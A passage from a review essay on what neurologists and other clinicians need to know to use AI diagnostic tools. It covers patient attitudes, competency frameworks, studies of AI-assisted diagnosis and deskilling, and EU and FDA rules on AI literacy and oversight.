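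Many participants disliked the term "AI", which they associated with computers acting on their own and applying what they had learned to new tasks. They preferred "computer software" or "developed using machine learning". One participant warned that changing the wording could seem disingenuous and reduce trust further. This objection is serious because a patient who later learns that the "software" was AI may feel deceived. The neurologist can explain that the program compares the patient's scan and test scores with those of other people, and add that it is a form of AI.

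The focus group was small, the researchers took part in the discussion, and at least one author is affiliated with a company, AINOSTICS. *Assessing the Views of Professionals, Patients, and Care Partners* (van Gils, Visser and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger survey of 50 memory clinic patients and 46 relatives or other carers. Of these 96 people, 72% were positive about clinicians using computer tools for diagnosis and 76% about using them to predict the course of symptoms. But 80 of them came from two Amsterdam research cohorts, and more than half were highly educated. People who have already joined research may trust new technology more than others do.

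Clinicians disagree about whether a probability is worth sharing with patients. One geriatrician told van Gils and colleagues that a result such as "64% chance of Alzheimer's disease" would be of no use. Yet van Gils and colleagues cite evidence that most patients and carers value precise information about diagnosis and prognosis, and that clinicians are often reluctant to discuss it. The bookkeeper's 57% becomes more useful when the neurologist connects it to a decision. It is high enough to justify offering a spinal fluid test, but it leaves a 43% chance that she does not have the disease. She also needs to know that 57% is the chance that she has the disease now, not a prediction of when dementia might begin.

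Neither study tested which explanations patients understand best. In the survey, 44% of the clinicians were willing to use both online communication tools and communication skills training, so many clinicians might welcome such research.

### Published lists of competencies

Researchers have been trying to define these skills for several years. *Considering Clinician Competencies for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Tools* (Garvey, Thomas Craig and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the early literature. *AI in the Health Sector*, a 2025 systematic review, proposes that health professionals learn the basics of AI, use it ethically, manage health data, evaluate tools rigorously, and communicate results to patients and colleagues. But according to *A Competency Framework for Medical AI Education*, published in May 2026, medical professionals still had no dedicated framework. UNESCO's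 general guidelines on AI literacy, for instance, do not cover the specific demands of clinical practice.

Neurology organisations have mostly endorsed broad principles. According to its *Position Statements* page, the American Academy of Neurology endorses the American Medical Association's 2023 principles for AI. The International Federation of Clinical Neurophysiology (IFCN), whose field includes EEG and nerve tests, issued *IFCN position statement* (Husain, Beniczky and colleagues, 2026) in April 2026. The statement welcomes real-time decision support from AI and emphasises patient safety, clinical integrity and scientific rigour. Practical Neurology's *Medical-Legal Issues Related to the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that a physician must oversee the use of generative AI and know that it can "hallucinate", or produce plausible but false statements.

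According to these documents, clinicians need to do more than operate the software. A list of competencies can guide a course, while a position statement mainly sets out values. A neurologist could accept all of these principles and still mistake a BrainSee score of 80 for an 80% risk. To find out whether a neurologist can "evaluate a tool", a teacher would need to set a task, such as noticing that a patient took the memory test without hearing aids.

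Very little evidence shows that teaching these competencies improves diagnosis. *AI in the Health Sector* describes its list as only a first proposal, which educators may need to change after evaluating the new courses. The Pakistani chatbot trial could not measure the effect of its physicians' AI training because it had no untrained group.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter course for 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. Students who had done poorly at first improved the most.

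The students also rated how much the AI had influenced them. Both those who improved and those who got worse gave higher ratings than those whose accuracy did not change. They could apparently tell that the chatbot had changed their answers, but not whether it had helped. A lecture on AI's limits is unlikely to be enough to correct this. Hayden and colleagues recommend adding practice cases and a discussion led by a teacher, who could show students which changes were mistakes. They did not compare this approach with other training. The students were also only in their second year and knew much less medicine than a neurologist does.

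### Skills to keep without the software

Clinicians still need unaided skills when software fails, when a patient falls outside its range, and when they have to check its answer. Some tools also depend on those skills for their input, as Schramm, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) showed in *Performing Best When Needed Least*, published in *Radiology*. They selected 40 brain MRI scans from a Munich hospital, all difficult enough for a specialist neuroradiology exam. Three groups read the scans: neuroradiologists, radiology residents, and neurology or neurosurgery residents with no formal radiology training.

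Each reader wrote a description of the main finding and listed up to three possible diagnoses. Three language models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) then suggested diagnoses from the descriptions, without seeing the scans. All three models did best with the neuroradiologists' descriptions and worst with those by the neurology and neurosurgery residents. The neuroradiologists' descriptions were more correct and more complete.

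The readers then saw GPT-4.1's suggestions, which were based on the readers' descriptions, and could revise their answers. The neurology and neurosurgery residents gained most in both accuracy and confidence but remained less accurate than the neuroradiologists, who gained little because they had done well unaided. Readers switched from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one less often than they corrected a wrong answer or rejected a correct suggestion.

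So the people who most needed the model's help gave it the poorest information. If a resident overlooks a second lesion, a model working only from the resident's description cannot take it into account. If the resident misdescribes the first lesion, the model may repeat the error, and its agreement is then worth little as a second opinion. Models that read the scan directly could avoid this problem, and a trial using them might find a different pattern. But such models would still depend on a neurologist to ask the husband the right questions and examine the patient's walk.

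Doctors may also lose skills they already have, which researchers call deskilling. The only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced software to mark suspected adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. They looked only at examinations done without the software, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

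| | Before AI became routine | After AI became routine |
|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies done without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The fall remained after adjustment for other factors.

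This before-and-after comparison does not prove that AI caused the decline. The study did not randomise doctors or patients, and it had no group of centres without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway. The patients examined without AI may also have changed. For instance, doctors may have used the software for those most likely to have adenomas, which would leave fewer to find in the unaided examinations. Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they had grown used to the software's marks. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts.

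Even if doctors lose some unaided skill, their patients may still be better off overall. In two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, similar software raised adenoma detection by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI, and afterwards in 37% with it and 22% without it. That doctor will find adenomas in more patients than before if they use the software in more than 40% of examinations, but the patients they examine without it will be more likely to have an adenoma missed.

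Neurology has no known equivalent of the colonoscopy study. Sánchez searched for research on doctors in any specialty up to August 2026 and found no other direct study of unaided performance after routine AI use, although a single author selected the sources and could have missed one. A hospital that uses software to detect brain bleeds could run a stronger test. Every few months, its radiologists would read a set of scans without the software, and the hospital would compare their performance with that of radiologists elsewhere who have never had it.

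The endoscopists were experienced, so the study is evidence only about losing a skill. A neurology resident who has always seen an AI's answer may never learn to interpret a scan alone. A before-and-after comparison could not detect this, because there would be no earlier unaided performance to compare against. Researchers would have to train some residents with AI and others without it, then test both groups unaided. The *Radiology* study does not answer the question, because it measured how well residents did with help, not what they learned.

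The two problems also call for different remedies. An experienced neurologist might keep a skill by regularly working without the tool. Teachers have to decide how much unaided practice residents should have before they start using it. Withholding the tool for years would deny residents, and possibly their patients, the help that benefits beginners most. One compromise is to have residents write down their own description and diagnosis before they see the tool's output.

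Clinicians do not need to keep every skill. Few patients would suffer if neurologists became worse at judging the size of the hippocampus by eye, provided that reliable software measured it. It would be much riskier to lose the ability to take a history from a relative, examine a patient, describe a scan or think of diseases the tool does not cover, because clinicians use those skills to decide whether the tool's output makes sense. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly check what clinicians can do unaided, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

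### What the law requires

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required organisations that supply or use AI to attend to their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. A hospital that uses an AI dementia tool is a "deployer" under the Act, so this duty applies to it.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened hospitals' duty on staff AI literacy from 27 July 2026. Hospitals previously had to take measures to ensure that staff were sufficiently AI-literate. They now have to take measures to help staff develop AI literacy, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. They must still consider their staff's experience, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the AI. The lawmakers argued that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation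 and was especially burdensome for small companies.

The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator, explains in *AI literacy* that the law prescribes no standard course or certificate. It still advises organisations to document their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm. A hospital could therefore comply with the literacy rule without testing whether its neurologists can interpret an AI flag, but it might find the lack of testing harder to defend after a misdiagnosis.

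The rules on human oversight are more demanding but do not yet apply. Article 14 of the AI Act will require developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and remain aware of automation bias. Hospitals will have to assign competent people to this oversight under Article 26(2), according to the website Agent Liability EU. High-risk AI in medical devices has to comply from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned, according to the law firm Cooley.

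Two provisions could narrow the effect on neurology. A system on the market before that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission can also limit some requirements where other product law gives equivalent protection, and has until 2 August 2027 to specify which. It can limit the design rules in Article 14 but not the hospital's duty under Article 26 to assign competent people.

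In the United States, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains which software the agency regulates as a medical device. It is not binding and places no duties on clinicians. To fall outside device regulation, software must meet four criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as brain scans.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
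- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its advice, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Software that reads a brain scan therefore remains a device. A program that uses the diagnosis, age and preferences of a patient with cognitive impairment to draft a treatment plan can avoid FDA enforcement, unless it also analyses PET scans. A stroke alarm remains a device even if it uses only written records. The FDA reasons that a clinician who must act urgently has too little time to review the basis for the alarm, and that time pressure increases automation bias.

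To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers explain whom the software is for, what data it needs, what data they built it on and how well it performed in studies. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. In the agency's example, the developers of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram disclose that they trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites. This is not enough, because clinicians cannot see how the cases varied by site or ethnicity, or which factors led to a recommendation. The bookkeeper's neurologist needs the same information about a tool that reads scans, but these recommendations are for software that developers want to keep outside device regulation.

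The FDA also does not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise qualifying software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. A clinician who sees only one diagnosis has to think of the alternatives, and may need to judge whether leaving them out was justified.

### Training or better design

Clinicians need training because software lacks some of the information they must consider. An on-screen warning would not have revealed that the bookkeeper had taken her test without hearing aids, and developers cannot calculate how much a neurologist has already inferred from her scan. Clinicians also need to learn how to use a tool. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases in general medicine. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone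 scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that poor prompting, anchoring and the rejection of correct advice might explain these results, but they tested none of these explanations. The acute care clinicians surveyed by Darla and colleagues also named insufficient training as a barrier to using AI.

The argument for software design is that people make predictable errors even when they know about them, as the trained physicians in Pakistan did. A change to the software reaches every user at once. The pop-up in the Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial, for example, worked without extra teaching. Training also could not have shown individual doctors that the sepsis model was missing most cases.

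Developers often add an explanation after a model has made its prediction, for example by highlighting the parts of a scan that supposedly influenced it. Sánchez warns that these explanations only approximate the model's calculations and can change after small alterations to the input, and that explanations of the same prediction can contradict one another. A neurologist might trust a wrong prediction more because the highlighted area looks plausible. Clinicians also tend to prefer passive alerts, which are easier to miss, so their preferences are not a safe guide to design.

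No trial described here compared training with redesign, so the evidence does not show which prevents more errors. Each problem can still be the responsibility of whoever is able to detect it. Developers and hospitals should have to find errors that appear only across many patients, such as poor calibration or a high rate of missed cases, and should show clinicians the limits of each prediction. Clinicians have to learn to handle what only they can find out, such as an unreliable test result, a disease the tool does not cover or a patient's wishes. They also need time to apply their training. A neurologist with ten minutes for the bookkeeper may know that she should repeat the memory test but be unable to arrange it.
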